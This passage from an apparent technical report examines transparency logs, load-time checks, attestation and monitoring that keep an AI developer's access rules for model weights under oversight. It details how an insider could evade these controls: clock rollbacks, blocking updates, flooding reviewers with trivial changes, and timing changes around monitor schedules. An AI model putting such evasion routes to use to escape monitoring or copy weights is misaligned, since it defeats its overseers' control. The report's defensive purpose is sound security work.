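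The log uses a verifiable random function to turn each pair of label and version number into a search key, a string of bits that determines where to store the commitment. The function's outputs look random, and only the holder of a secret key can compute them, though the holder can prove to others that a particular output is correct. Outsiders therefore can't guess a model's code name and search the log for it.

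The commitments go into a prefix tree. A search starts at the top and goes left if the next bit of the search key is 0 and right if it is 1. It ends at the commitment, at an empty place or at an entry with a different search key, so the log can prove that a version is present or absent. After each update to the prefix tree, its new root and the time go into an ordinary Merkle-tree log, which provides the consistency proofs. One update can include any number of changes, so this design also works with fixed intervals.

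To prove which version is the latest, the log answers a fixed series of lookups that McMillion and Linker call a binary ladder. It tries versions 0, 1, 3, 7 and so on, each one less than a power of two, until one is missing. It then narrows the gap by repeated halving. For the fictional developer's policy, whose latest version is v6, the lookups are:

| Version | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
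| Result | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Present |

Every reader of the same tree makes the same lookups, so the log can't show one reader v6 as the latest version and another reader v5. A policy with 10,000 versions would need 28 lookups. At about 14 hashes each, they take up around 12 kilobytes before the log removes duplicates, compared with 448 bytes for a single inclusion proof in a simple log.

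Monitoring is the larger burden because there is no efficient way to prove that a new prefix tree keeps everything in the previous one. The ladder for v6 does not include a lookup of v2, so an administrator could drop v2 from later prefix trees and this check would still pass. The root from 14 March would still cover v2, but somebody has to check that tree.

In Key Transparency, the label's owner does this job, regularly confirming that past versions are still in place and that any new ones are legitimate. This works for messaging because users want to know if the operator has replaced their keys. With access rules, the developer is both owner and operator, so it would be checking itself. An outside monitor would have to take the owner's role and receive the openings. The draft also allows a third-party auditor, which makes most checks by other users unnecessary as long as the auditor and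 the operator aren't both dishonest.

The draft lets operators discard entries after a set lifetime, but a policy log should not allow this. A developer with a single policy does not need this design, because the last entry in a simple log is always the latest version. The design becomes worthwhile when there are many policies and many readers, each with a right to see a few of them.

### Proving facts about rules that stay secret

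Opening a commitment reveals the document to at least one outsider. AUDIT, the court system designed by Frankle and colleagues, also lets the public check some facts about orders whose commitments nobody has opened.

A judge posts a cryptographic commitment to each order on a public append-only ledger. The investigating agency posts a commitment to the request it sends the company, and the company posts one to the data it returns. The agency and the company must each add a zero-knowledge argument, a short proof that shows a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The agency's argument might show that the email address in its request is the one the judge approved, without revealing the address. In 2016, police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. Under this scheme, a forged order would match no judge's commitment,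 so the prosecutor could not have produced a valid argument.

The tests used a 16-core computer and documents of up to 1,232 bytes. Every argument was 287 bytes long, plus the commitments it referred to. The public needs a verification key for each type of statement:

| Statement | Verification key | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| The author can open this commitment | 10.6 KB | A few milliseconds |
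| Two commitments contain the same text | 20.8 KB | A few milliseconds |
| A commitment contains the same text as one of 100 others | 1.0 MB | 40 milliseconds |
| A commitment contains the same text as one of 1,000 others | 10.2 MB | 338 milliseconds |

Producing an argument took from a few seconds to a couple of minutes. The last two statements are useful when a direct link would reveal too much, such as which judge approved a request and when.

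An AI developer could use the first kind of argument to show, on the day it logs a version, that it has both the document and the salt. It could use the second to show that v3 restored the rules of v1 without revealing either version. Outsiders would learn more from a proof that no single person can copy the weights under the rules, but such a proof requires evaluating the rules rather than comparing two texts. Frankle and colleagues' software can handle such statements in principle, but they didn't test any. Producing an argument also takes longer for longer documents, and a 200-kilobyte policy is about 160 times as long as the largest document they tested.

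The arguments also depend on an honest setup. Anyone who keeps the secret random numbers used to create the keys can "prove" false statements, so the developer must not generate the keys alone. If several organisations generate them together, the setup is secure as long as at least one of them is honest.

AUDIT can also add up figures that courts want to keep confidential. Each judge splits a number, such as how many orders they issued, into 12 random-looking shares and sends one to each of 12 appeals courts. The appeals courts compute the total together without seeing any judge's number. In a test with simulated judges and random data, this took less than 20 seconds for 1,000 judges. When the judges computed the total among themselves, it took nearly eight minutes for 300 judges. AI developers could use this method to publish how many people across the industry can copy model weights. At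 least three companies would have to take part, because with two, each could subtract its own number from the total to find the other's.

AUDIT builds on *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, in which Goldwasser and Park propose a scheme for courts that apply secret law. They designed it so it could run on the Ethereum blockchain. Frankle and colleagues suggest that AUDIT could also cover clinical trials and secret public spending, but they tested it only for surveillance orders.

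Their design relies on judges to log orders honestly, and on agencies and companies to report each other. If an agency and a company collude, they can post nothing, or post a false but consistent story, and the cryptography won't reveal it. The team proposes that a judge check the ledger when the data turns up as evidence in court. An AI developer writes its rules, applies them and keeps the record, so it could do all of this without colluding with anyone. It could post valid cryptographic arguments for every rule in the log while its servers applied different rules.

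## Making systems refuse rules that are not in the log

A transparency log proves which rules the developer recorded, but not which rules its servers enforced. If the administrator edits the live rules on the policy decision point without logging v2, every proof remains valid, and an auditor who reads every entry finds no trace of the change.

A developer can close this gap by having the policy decision point load only rule versions that are in the log, so that an unlogged rule never takes effect. Browsers do something similar when they refuse certificates that don't carry a log operator's promise to record them.

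### What the policy decision point checks

To load v2, the administrator now has to send the policy decision point the text, its salt, an inclusion proof and the latest checkpoint with its cosignatures. The policy decision point goes through five steps:

1. It hashes the text with the salt to get the commitment, then uses the inclusion proof to compute a root.
2. It compares this root with the one in the checkpoint, and checks the developer's signature and the cosignatures of five of the seven witnesses.
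3. It checks that those five cosignatures are less than two hours old.
4. It checks that v2 is the last entry in the tree. The checkpoint has size three, so v2 must be the third entry.
5. It checks a consistency proof from the last checkpoint it accepted, then saves the new checkpoint.

If any step fails, the policy decision point keeps its current rules and raises an alarm.

The calculations are fast, though collecting the cosignatures takes longer. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) timed similar operations on an Apple M4 Pro processor. Verifying a signature took about 26 microseconds, and verifying an inclusion proof in a tree of 100,000 records took about 4. At those speeds, verifying six signatures and one proof would take about 160 microseconds, and hashing a 200-kilobyte policy would add roughly 400.

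### Hidden changes, brief changes and old permissions

With this check, the administrator has to log v2 before it can take effect. By the time it does, at least five witnesses have signed a root that covers it, and the entry will still be in the log in June.

A permission granted only briefly still leaves two entries in the log. Suppose v2, which adds the permission, takes effect at 3 a.m., and the administrator wants the old rules back at 5 a.m. The policy decision point won't reload v1, because v1 is no longer the last entry. The administrator has to log the old rules again as a new version, and the cosignatures date both changes.

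Steps 3 and 4 stop the administrator from reviving old permissions. Entries never leave the log, so v2 still has a valid inclusion proof after v3 replaces it. Suppose the administrator sends v2 again in early April, when the log holds five versions. Sending it with the old checkpoint of size three fails because that checkpoint's cosignatures are weeks out of date. Sending it with the current checkpoint fails because v2 is the third of five entries, not the latest. Without step 4, anyone who could send files to the policy decision point could bring back any earlier permissive version in the log.

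The administrator could also block delivery of v3 to keep v2 in use. The policy decision point therefore has to repeat the check on its current version, perhaps every hour. If it can't get a recent checkpoint in which that version is the last entry, it should treat the version as out of date. When several policies share a log, the last entry may belong to a different policy, so the policy decision point needs Key Transparency's binary ladder to find the latest version of its own policy.

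All of this depends on the machine's clock, because an administrator who turns it back to 14 March makes the old cosignatures look fresh. The policy decision point can still refuse any checkpoint smaller than the one saved in step 5. But restoring the whole machine from an old backup would erase that saved checkpoint, and Beshane lists such rollbacks among the attacks that the prototype doesn't stop.

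### Systems that already refuse unlogged changes

The closest precedent is an unnamed payment company that, according to transparency.dev, uses Trillian to log every configuration change to its production servers. A program on each server, called an agent, applies a change only after confirming that the log contains the request. Each agent also checks the log's consistency against old checkpoints it has kept. In the general design, an agent that finds a conflict stops working and raises an alarm, so anyone rewriting the log would have to get the altered log past every agent at once. Agents could also require extra approvals for high-risk commands. The description includes no figures for delay or cost.

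An AI developer could treat access rules as another kind of configuration. But the payment company's agents all run on its own servers, so someone with authority over the whole fleet could replace every agent at once. Outside witnesses would make that harder to hide, because they would still have the old checkpoints.

*Policy Transparency* (Ferraiuolo, Behjati and colleagues, 2022) puts the logging requirement in the policy. Its design, PolyLog, helps companies decide whether to accept a piece of software. A policy might require approval from a qualified reviewer and a pass from a testing tool, with an inclusion proof showing that each is in the log. The company refuses the software if any of this evidence is missing, and a reviewer who approves a backdoor can't later hide the approval.

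PolyLog can't delete evidence that turns out to be wrong, so it has revocation monitors, which are programs that scan the log and issue a statement when, for example, a library appears in a database of security flaws. The policy accepts the library unless such a statement has arrived. An attacker who blocks the statement can keep a dangerous library in use, just as the administrator could keep v2 in use by blocking v3. An expiry date is safer because it takes effect without any message. In the paper's main example, a release is acceptable for only 30 days.

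For offline computers, the design includes summary claims, which are saved results of earlier checks. These make checking faster but can hide a later revocation, so an access policy would need to make them expire quickly. Ferraiuolo and colleagues also argue that inclusion proofs, together with full audits of a public log, prevent split views. Inclusion proofs alone do not prevent them, since v2 and its decoy each had a valid one. Ferraiuolo and colleagues built a prototype of the policy language and part of the surrounding system, but they did not connect the revocation monitors to it or measure its speed.

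The large deployments check software downloads. In this practice, called binary transparency, the hash of every release goes in a log so that users' computers can refuse anything else. *Proposal* (Cox and Valsorda, 2019) describes such a log for Go, a programming language from Google. When a programmer adds or upgrades a module (a package of other people's code), the standard go command looks up its hash in the log and refuses a download that doesn't match. The command also saves the latest checkpoint and stops the build if a later one conflicts with it.

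Chubin (2021), in *go.sum security error*, asked other programmers about one such refusal. The module's author had apparently published version 1.1.1 and then moved that version number to different code. One reply suggested switching off the check as a temporary, insecure workaround, and a later reply explained that the refusal was correct. People under pressure at an AI developer would look for a similar workaround, so no single administrator should be able to switch off the check at the policy decision point.

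The go command contacts the log only when a programmer adds or changes a module, which keeps the overhead of checking low. Cox and Valsorda estimated that the log would start with about 3 million module versions at 200 bytes each, or 600 megabytes. They did not report how much delay checking adds.

NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that each package signed with Sigstore, a free service for signing software, comes with a bundle containing its log entry and inclusion proof. The user's checking program, often Sigstore's own Cosign, can refuse a package without a valid entry and rarely needs to go online. The signer has to wait for the log, which publishes a checkpoint about every two seconds. Sigstore's *Client statistics* reports around 20 million new entries a week. A policy version could carry its proof in the same way, so the policy decision point could load it without contacting the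 log.

### Faults and tampering in the checking software

The load-time check moves trust from the log to the program that does the checking. In May 2026, the Go project (2026) disclosed a flaw in the go command that affected people who download modules through a proxy, an intermediary server that can also relay answers from the log. A malicious proxy could return an empty answer, or one about an unrelated module, and the go command would accept the download as if it had passed the check. The proxy still couldn't forge a hash, because the log signs its answers. OSV's *CVE-2026-42501* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, rates the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10.

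The flaw even let a proxy supply an altered copy of Go's own tools, which the go command would then run. Go's source code requires a log lookup for those tools even if the user has switched the log off for everything else, but the lookup gave no protection while an empty answer counted as a pass.

Cosign had a similar problem. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22703* (2026) describes how a crafted bundle could pass the check with a genuine log entry for something else. In both cases the log was intact, and the error was in how a program interpreted the log's response. An AI developer could look for such errors by regularly sending its policy decision points an unlogged version of the rules, an outdated version and an empty proof, and checking that they refuse all three.

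An administrator with full control of the machine could bypass the check without exploiting a flaw, either by installing a policy decision point that lacks it or by replacing the list of witnesses. To make this detectable, the developer can log the hash of every approved build of the policy decision point, including the witness list and quorum. But an altered machine could report the hash of an approved build, so outsiders also need evidence of what it is running.

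Remote attestation supplies that evidence. As a machine starts, it measures its hardware and software, typically by hashing each program before running it. A chip signs the measurements with a key that software can't extract. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* describes how an outside verifier then assesses the machine before it gets access to protected resources. For model weights, the protected resource could be a decryption key, which a key server would release only to machines whose measurements matched a logged build. An administrator who removed the check could then no longer decrypt the weights.

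Apple uses this combination for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the user's device enforces the check by encrypting each request so that only servers with attested, publicly logged software can read it. Apple promises to publish each logged build within 90 days or when the relevant update becomes available, whichever is earlier. Apple does not report how much delay the check adds.

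In 2026 Apple began extending the service to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware involved. For components that could leak user data, attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so an attacker cannot fake an attestation with one vendor's compromised key alone. Apple planned to phase in all the protections over a summer preview.

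In Private Cloud Compute, Apple's customers hold the devices that refuse bad servers, whereas an AI developer owns its storage, its policy decision points and probably its key server. The developer can have two of its machines check each other, as in Google's Private AI Compute, a similar service whose programs attest to one another before exchanging data. That stops someone who controls only one of the machines, but to stop someone who can order changes to both, an outside organisation would have to hold part of the decryption key.

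Attestation identifies the software but can't show that it is correct, so a go command with the May 2026 flaw would have passed. People still have to review the code, which is slow. NCC Group (2025), a security company, spent 21 person-days on the architecture of Private AI Compute, another 20 on the attestation and encryption between its parts, and 44 on a group of components that included its log.

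Even a perfect policy decision point can check only the requests that reach it. If someone can read the weights by another route, such as an old backup, no rule has to change, so nothing is added to the log. The developer needs to find and close those routes with other controls.

### Decision records and replay

Records of individual decisions give investigators a second source of evidence. If each record includes the hash of the policy version used to make the decision, an auditor can look for that hash in the log and then replay the request under the same rules. The auditor doesn't have to work out from dates which version a machine was using.

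The Netherlands now has a government standard for such records. Digital Government's *PGDI introduces 2 new digital authorisation standards* (2026) reports its introduction on 20 August. In the draft text by Hofman, van der Meer and Trimpe, in *Authorization Decision Log*, every decision produces exactly one record, and the policy decision point should save it before giving its answer. The standard has four levels of detail:

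| Level | What the record adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | The request and the decision |
| 2 | The exact version of the policies |
| 3 | All other information used, such as a person's role |
| 4 | The software and settings that produced the decision |

Only level 4 guarantees that an auditor can replay the decision. Hofman and colleagues don't recommend it for every system, because detailed records take up space and can expose private data. A policy log reduces the space needed, because each record needs only the hash of the policy version and the details of the request.

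The standard lets a record identify its policy by a version number, a hash or a timestamp, as long as someone can retrieve the text. Only the hash is safe against a dishonest administrator, who could keep the label "version 2" and change the text behind it. Hofman and colleagues also discourage storing decisions for reuse. A stored "permit" issued under v2 on 16 March could let the administrator copy the weights on 18 March, after v3 had ended the permission.

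An auditor comparing these records with the policy log could find several kinds of mismatch:

| Finding | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The hash is not in the log | The policy decision point used an unlogged version |
| The hash belongs to a version that was out of date | Someone reloaded old rules, or an update never arrived |
| The hash is current, but replay gives a different decision | The policy version lacks an input, or someone altered the engine |
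| The storage system released a file without a matching decision | The request bypassed the policy decision point |

The fourth check requires a separate record from the storage system. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a proposed format for evidence about decisions by AI systems, records each decision separately from the action that follows. The decision record includes a hash of the action authorised, and the action record includes a hash of the action carried out. If the policy decision point permits a download of one file and the storage system sends a whole folder, the two hashes differ. Abak also stresses that a signature doesn't make a record true, because whoever holds the key can sign a false report.

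### What durable records cost

A record is useful only if it survives. If the policy decision point answers first and saves the record later, a crash in between can erase the evidence after the download has begun. Beshane built a prototype that returns a signed receipt with each decision, stating whether the record had safely reached the disk. Each decision is tied to a hash of the exact policy text. The tests used a single computer with four parallel workers and a simple text-matching policy:

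| Before the decision is returned | Median delay | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 0.9 microseconds | 1,717,597 |
| Signed record, not yet forced to disk | 141.9 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Signed record, forced to disk | 16.0 milliseconds | about 240 |

Adding workers didn't speed up the slowest setting, which stayed near 243 decisions a second. The records have to stay in order, so only one worker could write at a time. The median delay rose from about 4 milliseconds with one worker to 32 with eight.

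The slowest setting is the obvious choice for copying model weights. It adds only 16 milliseconds to a download that takes minutes, and it prevents an insider from erasing the evidence by crashing the server at the right moment. Ordinary questions to a model are far more frequent, so a developer might accept the faster setting for those and risk losing the last few records in a crash.

Someone who holds a receipt can later challenge the developer to produce the matching record. An insider who copied the weights would not want to issue that challenge, so the storage system should keep the receipt or, better, send it to someone outside the administrator's control.

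Beshane's prototype also gathers records into signed Merkle trees, and sealing 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds. The operator could still drop records before sealing them, or sign two conflicting trees. If an AI developer put each tree's root in its witnessed log, say every minute, the administrator would have at most a minute to remove a record undetected. Logging the roots would not expose a record that was false from the start. Beshane's design, like the load-time check, assumes that nobody has replaced the software.

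### When the log or the witnesses are down

If the log is offline, the policy decision point can't load new rules. After two hours, it also can't confirm that its current rules are still the latest. It could then refuse all requests, but a fault in the log would become a company-wide outage. It could instead keep applying the old rules, but then an administrator who wanted to keep v2 in force would only have to disconnect the policy decision point from the log.

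Cox and Valsorda faced the same choice and made any download that needs a lookup fail if the log is unreachable. Otherwise, they reasoned, an attacker could block the connection and make every module look genuine. The go command can be this strict because it seldom needs the log. A policy decision point needs a fresh checkpoint every two hours, so its rules for an outage should depend on how much harm each kind of access could do. It might allow questions to models for another day under the last confirmed version of the access rules, but stop all copying of weights after the two hours.

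The log is likely to cause more downtime than the witnesses. Sigstore's *rekor tiles* gives a target of 99.5% availability for its public log, which allows almost 44 hours of downtime a year. If seven witnesses were each available 99% of the time and failed independently, there would be only about 18 minutes a year when fewer than five were available. A developer could reduce the log's downtime by keeping it on several servers, but its administrators could still switch it off deliberately. An outage must therefore never give anyone more access to the weights than they already had.

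### Emergency changes

Sometimes the rules have to change while the log is down. If the change only removes permissions, such as cutting off a stolen account, the policy decision point can apply it at once and the developer can log it afterwards. Software should confirm that the new version permits nothing the old one refused, because deleting a line that forbids something can give people more access. Logging the change still matters, since someone trying to gain exclusive control of a model might begin by locking colleagues out.

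Giving someone new access in an emergency is more dangerous. One possible procedure would be:

1. Two designated people outside the administrator's team sign the emergency version, which expires after at most four hours.
2. The policy decision point loads it without an inclusion proof, keeps a copy, and sends a signed commitment to at least one outside organisation.
3. The developer adds the version to the log within 24 hours.
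4. If the deadline passes, the policy decision point accepts no further emergency versions until it receives an inclusion proof for the missing one.

The commitment held by the outside organisation works like a certificate log's signed promise. It provides evidence if the developer misses the deadline, and it prevents the developer from later substituting a milder version. If the policy decision point can't reach any outside organisation, it should refuse to widen access to the weights.

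By the time the developer logs the emergency version, it has expired, but as the last entry in the log it could still pass the load-time check. The policy decision point must therefore also check expiry dates, and the developer should log the restored rules immediately after the emergency version.

This procedure covers emergency changes to the rules, but engineers fixing an outage often want direct control of the server, which lets them bypass the rules altogether. Apple considers it exceptionally difficult to limit what people do with such access while using it, so its Private Cloud Compute servers have no remote command line, even for serious incidents. A developer could hardly run all its research computers without one, but it could remove it from the few servers that hold the decryption keys for its strongest models.

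## Whether anyone notices a change that has been logged

The load-time check forces the administrator to log v2 before using it to copy the model weights, and the witnesses cosign the new checkpoint without seeing the rule. Anyone entitled to read the entries can now detect the change, but it may be that no one does. In *Modern Transparency Logs*, Valsorda asks three basic questions about any log of this kind, one of which is "Who monitors entries?"

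Website certificates offer the best evidence on how well monitoring works, because their logs have been public for more than ten years.

### How logged certificates exposed Symantec

On 14 September 2015, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. A precertificate is the version of a certificate that an authority sends to the logs before issuing the final one. Google's staff found it in the logs and announced it four days later (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*). The precertificate had expired by then, because it was valid for only one day.

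After an investigation, Symantec reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the five organisations whose domains they named. Google then found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work", according to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015). Symantec looked again and reported another 164 certificates for existing domains, plus 2,458 for domains nobody had ever registered. Its first investigation had found less than 1% of the total it eventually reported.

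Symantec's staff had been issuing such certificates since April 2009, according to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*. For most of that time, no browser required authorities to log certificates. Chrome began requiring it for Extended Validation certificates less than nine months before Symantec issued the one for google.com, which happened to be of that kind. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

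In January 2017, Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, posted a list of certificates from the public logs that looked suspicious because they contained words such as "test" and "example". The list led investigators to CrossCert, a Korean company that issued certificates on Symantec's behalf. Mozilla counts 127 confirmed cases of wrongly issued certificates, going back to 2010. CrossCert's employees had overridden warnings in Symantec's software to issue some of them. The software recorded each override, but Symantec had no process for reviewing those records. It relied on outside audits of CrossCert, and CrossCert had narrowed the scope of its audit to save money.

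These discoveries ended Symantec's certificate business. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set a schedule for rejecting every certificate from Symantec's old systems by about 23 October 2018, and Symantec decided to sell the business to DigiCert. The logs worked well here because Google knew which certificates it had requested, outsiders could search for the rest, and browser makers could punish Symantec. The punishment still took three years from the first discovery.

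### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses behind website names. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. An attacker with one of these certificates who could intercept a user's traffic might have impersonated the service if the user's software trusted Fina. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's systems did not.

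Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives the sequence of events:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 February 2024, 11:07 | Fina issues the first certificate and revokes it 33 minutes later |
| 26 August 2025, 07:49 | Fina issues the last certificate |
| 1 September, 05:23 | Someone posts about the problem on Hacker News, a discussion site |
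| 2 September, 04:50 | Cloudflare receives a private report and misjudges it |
| 3 September, 02:35 | Cloudflare receives another private report and misjudges that too |
| 3 September, 10:59 | Cloudflare's team picks up a report on a public mailing list |
| 3 September, 21:27 | Microsoft says it is blocking the certificates |
| 4 September, 06:33 | Fina revokes the last valid certificate |

The first certificate had been public for 561 days before the Hacker News post. Cloudflare's team took another 54 hours to notice the warnings. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing and had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare could not verify this, but found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

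Cloudflare runs certificate logs and sells a service that watches for certificates like these, yet it missed the ones for its own IP address. It gives three reasons. Its system didn't send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. The system also lacked good filters, and there were too many certificates for staff to review by hand. Finally, Cloudflare hadn't turned on alerts for all its domains because they were so noisy.

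The company calls the detection lucky. Most programs that use the 1.1.1.1 service don't require certificates to be logged, so these would have worked just as well if Fina had left them out of the log. In an AI developer's policy log, the load-time check would remove that luck, but it would do nothing about the noisy alerts.

Fina revoked five of the twelve certificates within 35 minutes, one of them after 59 seconds. All twelve were still in the logs when people finally looked. A permission that lasted only two hours would likewise remain in a policy log.

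### How much monitoring services miss

Most site owners use a monitoring service that downloads the log entries and lets them search for their own domains; few read the logs themselves. *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) reports an October 2018 test of five such services. There was no complete list to compare them with, so the researchers pooled the results from all five. The pool contained 382,051 certificates for the 1,000 most popular websites. The best service, Censys, missed 12.6% of them, and Google's missed 52.3%.

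The team also obtained 102 certificates for its own domains. Four services found all of them within eight hours, but Facebook's service still lacked 21 about four weeks later. One cause of the gaps was volume, since even the smallest useful set of logs grew by 5 million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day. Another service, crt.sh, had left some records unprocessed for over a year.

Ayer founded SSLMate, one of the five services, and disputed the results for it in a reply to Kimura (2023), in *Reliability of Monitors*. According to Ayer, the researchers had read only the first of several pages of results and, when challenged, could not name one valid certificate that SSLMate had missed. Ayer has a commercial interest, but these objections are specific enough to cast doubt on the 47.1% figure for SSLMate. They don't explain the 21 certificates missing from Facebook's service.

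A follow-up study, *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024), reports a trial in early 2020 that found 14 design or implementation problems across six services. In one service, a search for "www.facebook.com" did not return certificates for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", although browsers treat the two names as the same. An attacker could have hidden a false certificate from anyone who relied on that service by obtaining it under a name in mixed capitals.

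No newer study appears to have repeated these measurements, but crt.sh has continued to fall behind. *Data loss/corruption, but database recovery in progress* (2024) describes a backlog of about 357 million entries that January, which took days to clear. In *Problems monitoring Yeti2025*, Stradling (2025) reported that crt.sh had a backlog of 90 million entries on a single log, where SSLMate's service had none. Users in *Crt.sh not updating* noticed another large backlog that had begun around 1 May 2026.

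Services that keep up with the logs can detect problems quickly. *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* describes finding, in one week, 16 certificate authorities that had made mistakes in logging their certificates.

A policy log would avoid most of the trouble with volume. If it gained 1,000 versions a month at 200 kilobytes each, the monitor would download 200 megabytes a month. The monitor could also check whether it had every entry, because the checkpoint gives the number of entries. Cloudflare's difficulty would remain, since somebody would still have to pick out one dangerous change among hundreds of harmless ones.

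### Reviewing 50 changes out of 1,000

Auditors usually check a sample. Symantec said its auditors chose the sample size with a risk model that considered factors including the certificate authority's past performance and the complexity of its software. For access rules, which changes are reviewed matters more than how many.

Suppose a developer logs 1,000 changes a month and its monitor has time to review 50. If the monitor picks them at random, a single bad change has a 5% chance of being reviewed. A temporary permission leaves two entries, so the chance that at least one is reviewed is 1 − (950/1,000 × 949/999), or just under 10%. An administrator who made one bad change every month for a year would still have a 54% chance (0.95^12) of having none reviewed.

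The monitor can do much better by having a program sort the changes according to the access they add. With the same 50 reviews, it could divide its time like this:

| What the change adds | Changes a month | Reviewed | Chance of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to copy weights, or to change the rules or the log | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Use of an unreleased model | 180 | 24 | 13% |
| Routine access, or none | 800 | 6 | 0.75% |

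The change in v2 belongs in the top row, so sorting raises its chance of review from 5% to 100%. Reviewers can still miss a bad change. If they recognise bad changes four times out of five, their chance of catching the one in v2 is 80% with sorting and 4% without.

Sorting also defeats attempts to flood the monitor with trivial changes. If the administrator adds 5,000 spelling corrections in the month of v2, the chance that a random sample of 50 includes v2 falls to 0.8%. In a sorted list, the corrections go to the bottom row and the top row still has 20 changes. To hide v2 there, the administrator would have to log hundreds of other changes that affect the weights, each with its own approvals. The monitor should treat such a jump as alarming, and the policy decision point could limit how many of these changes it loads in a day.

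The administrator could find a way to fool the sorting program, as mixed capitals fooled the certificate search. A dangerous change in the bottom row has only a 0.75% chance of review, which is lower than with random sampling. The monitor should therefore write, run and test its own program rather than rely on flags from the developer. Li and colleagues suggest having authorities issue certificates for test domains to see whether monitoring services find them. An AI developer's board could similarly order a few test changes a year, such as granting permission to copy a dummy file labelled as weights, without telling the monitor.

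### What a monitor needs to judge a change

The log holds only a commitment to each version, so the monitor first needs prompt access to the text and its salt. Web certificate logs have had a similar problem. In *Wyvern 2025h2 and Sphinx 2025h2 get-entries outage*, Ayer (2025) reported that two of DigiCert's logs had been refusing most requests to read entries for at least 24 hours. They were still accepting certificates, so browsers would trust tens of millions of certificates that monitors couldn't see. A policy decision point could avoid this by refusing any version that widens access to the weights until it receives the monitor's signed receipt for the opened text.

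The monitor should also compute for itself the difference between the old and new versions of the complete policy. A program that compared only the text of the rules would miss an administrator joining a group that could already copy the weights, much as Cloudflare's system missed certificates for IP addresses.

The monitor can then reject any entry whose description doesn't match its effect, such as the "routine clean-up" in v2. But the administrator could describe the change accurately and give a false reason for it, such as "temporary access to move the weights to the new data centre", and nothing in the log would show that the reason was false.

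Treitz and Künnemann note that judging whether a certificate is false depends on what the site's owner knows. Google could reject the google.com certificate at once because it had never asked for it. For access rules, the people who know whether the weights are really moving to a new data centre work for the developer, and some may report to the administrator. The monitor therefore needs a way to ask someone outside the administrator's team.

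A change is easier to judge if the developer has written down in advance what is acceptable. A standing rule might allow at most six people to copy weights, require them all to belong to the weights team, and forbid anyone from approving their own access. The monitor could then object to v2 without knowing anything about data centres. Symantec's 2,458 certificates for unregistered domains were equally easy to judge, because nobody could have had a right to them.

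The monitor should also check the claimed approvals. A valid signature doesn't prove that the approver read the change, so the monitor can call the approvers of changes in the top row of the table and ask what they agreed to. Symantec, as quoted by Mozilla, explained its test certificates partly by saying that the staff who verified requests did not always follow every step when the request came from a colleague. A tired engineer asked to approve the administrator's change might also skip steps.

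Small changes can also add up to something that no single review would have stopped. Once a month, the monitor should read the full list of people who can copy the weights. This takes minutes if the list is short, and it catches gradual growth. It misses permissions that were granted and removed between readings, so it can't replace reviewing each change.

### How long detection takes

The longest time between a change taking effect and a monitor raising the alarm is the sum of four delays:

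- the logging delay, from the moment the rule takes effect until the log contains it
- the checkpoint interval, until the monitor can get a cosigned checkpoint that covers the entry
- the reading interval, until the monitor next looks at new entries
- the time to judge, from opening the entry to deciding that it is wrong

A developer without a load-time check might add entries to the log every hour and have a monitor read them once a day. Another might have a policy decision point that rejects unlogged rules, a program that checks for new entries every five minutes, and a reviewer who is always on call.

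| Delay | Daily reading | Reviewer on call |
|---|---|---|
| Logging delay | 1 hour | None |
| Checkpoint interval | 1 hour | 1 minute |
| Reading interval | 24 hours | 5 minutes |
| Time to judge | 8 hours | 30 minutes |
| Longest total | 34 hours | 36 minutes |

With daily reading, the average wait for a change made at a random moment would be about 21 hours, since each of the first three delays would average half its maximum. But an administrator who knows the schedule can make the change just after the monitor has finished reading, so the longest total is safer to plan for. If the monitor doesn't work at weekends, the reading interval grows to 72 hours and the longest total to 82.

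People account for most of these delays, including the one in the 1.1.1.1 case. *Postcertificates for Revocation Transparency* (2022) measured how long certificates took to appear in Censys after an authority submitted them to a log. For the 11 busiest logs, the typical delay was well within the 24 hours that log operators usually allow. The other 560 days in the 1.1.1.1 case passed because nobody who read the entries reported a problem.

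Copying a model's weights can take less time than any of this. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. The time to copy it depends on the connection:

| Connection speed | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours |

On the fastest of these connections, the administrator would finish copying the model nine minutes before the on-call reviewer raised the alarm. If reviewers read the log daily instead, the administrator would finish more than a day before the alarm. An alarm raised after the model has been copied helps investigators but doesn't recover the weights.

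A developer can slow the copying by having the storage system limit all transfers of weights out of the data centre to a combined 100 megabits a second. Even the daily reader would then raise the alarm ten hours before the copy was complete. Someone would still have to stop the transfer in time, and in the 1.1.1.1 case Microsoft's block came more than nine hours after Cloudflare declared an incident.

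Alternatively, the developer could delay new permissions to copy weights until 48 hours after the log records them, which would give the daily reader time to object before anyone could use them. The policy decision point would measure the wait from the dates in the witnesses' cosignatures, so the administrator couldn't shorten it by backdating the entry. Emergency permissions can't wait two days, so the on-call reviewer would have to check those as they were granted.

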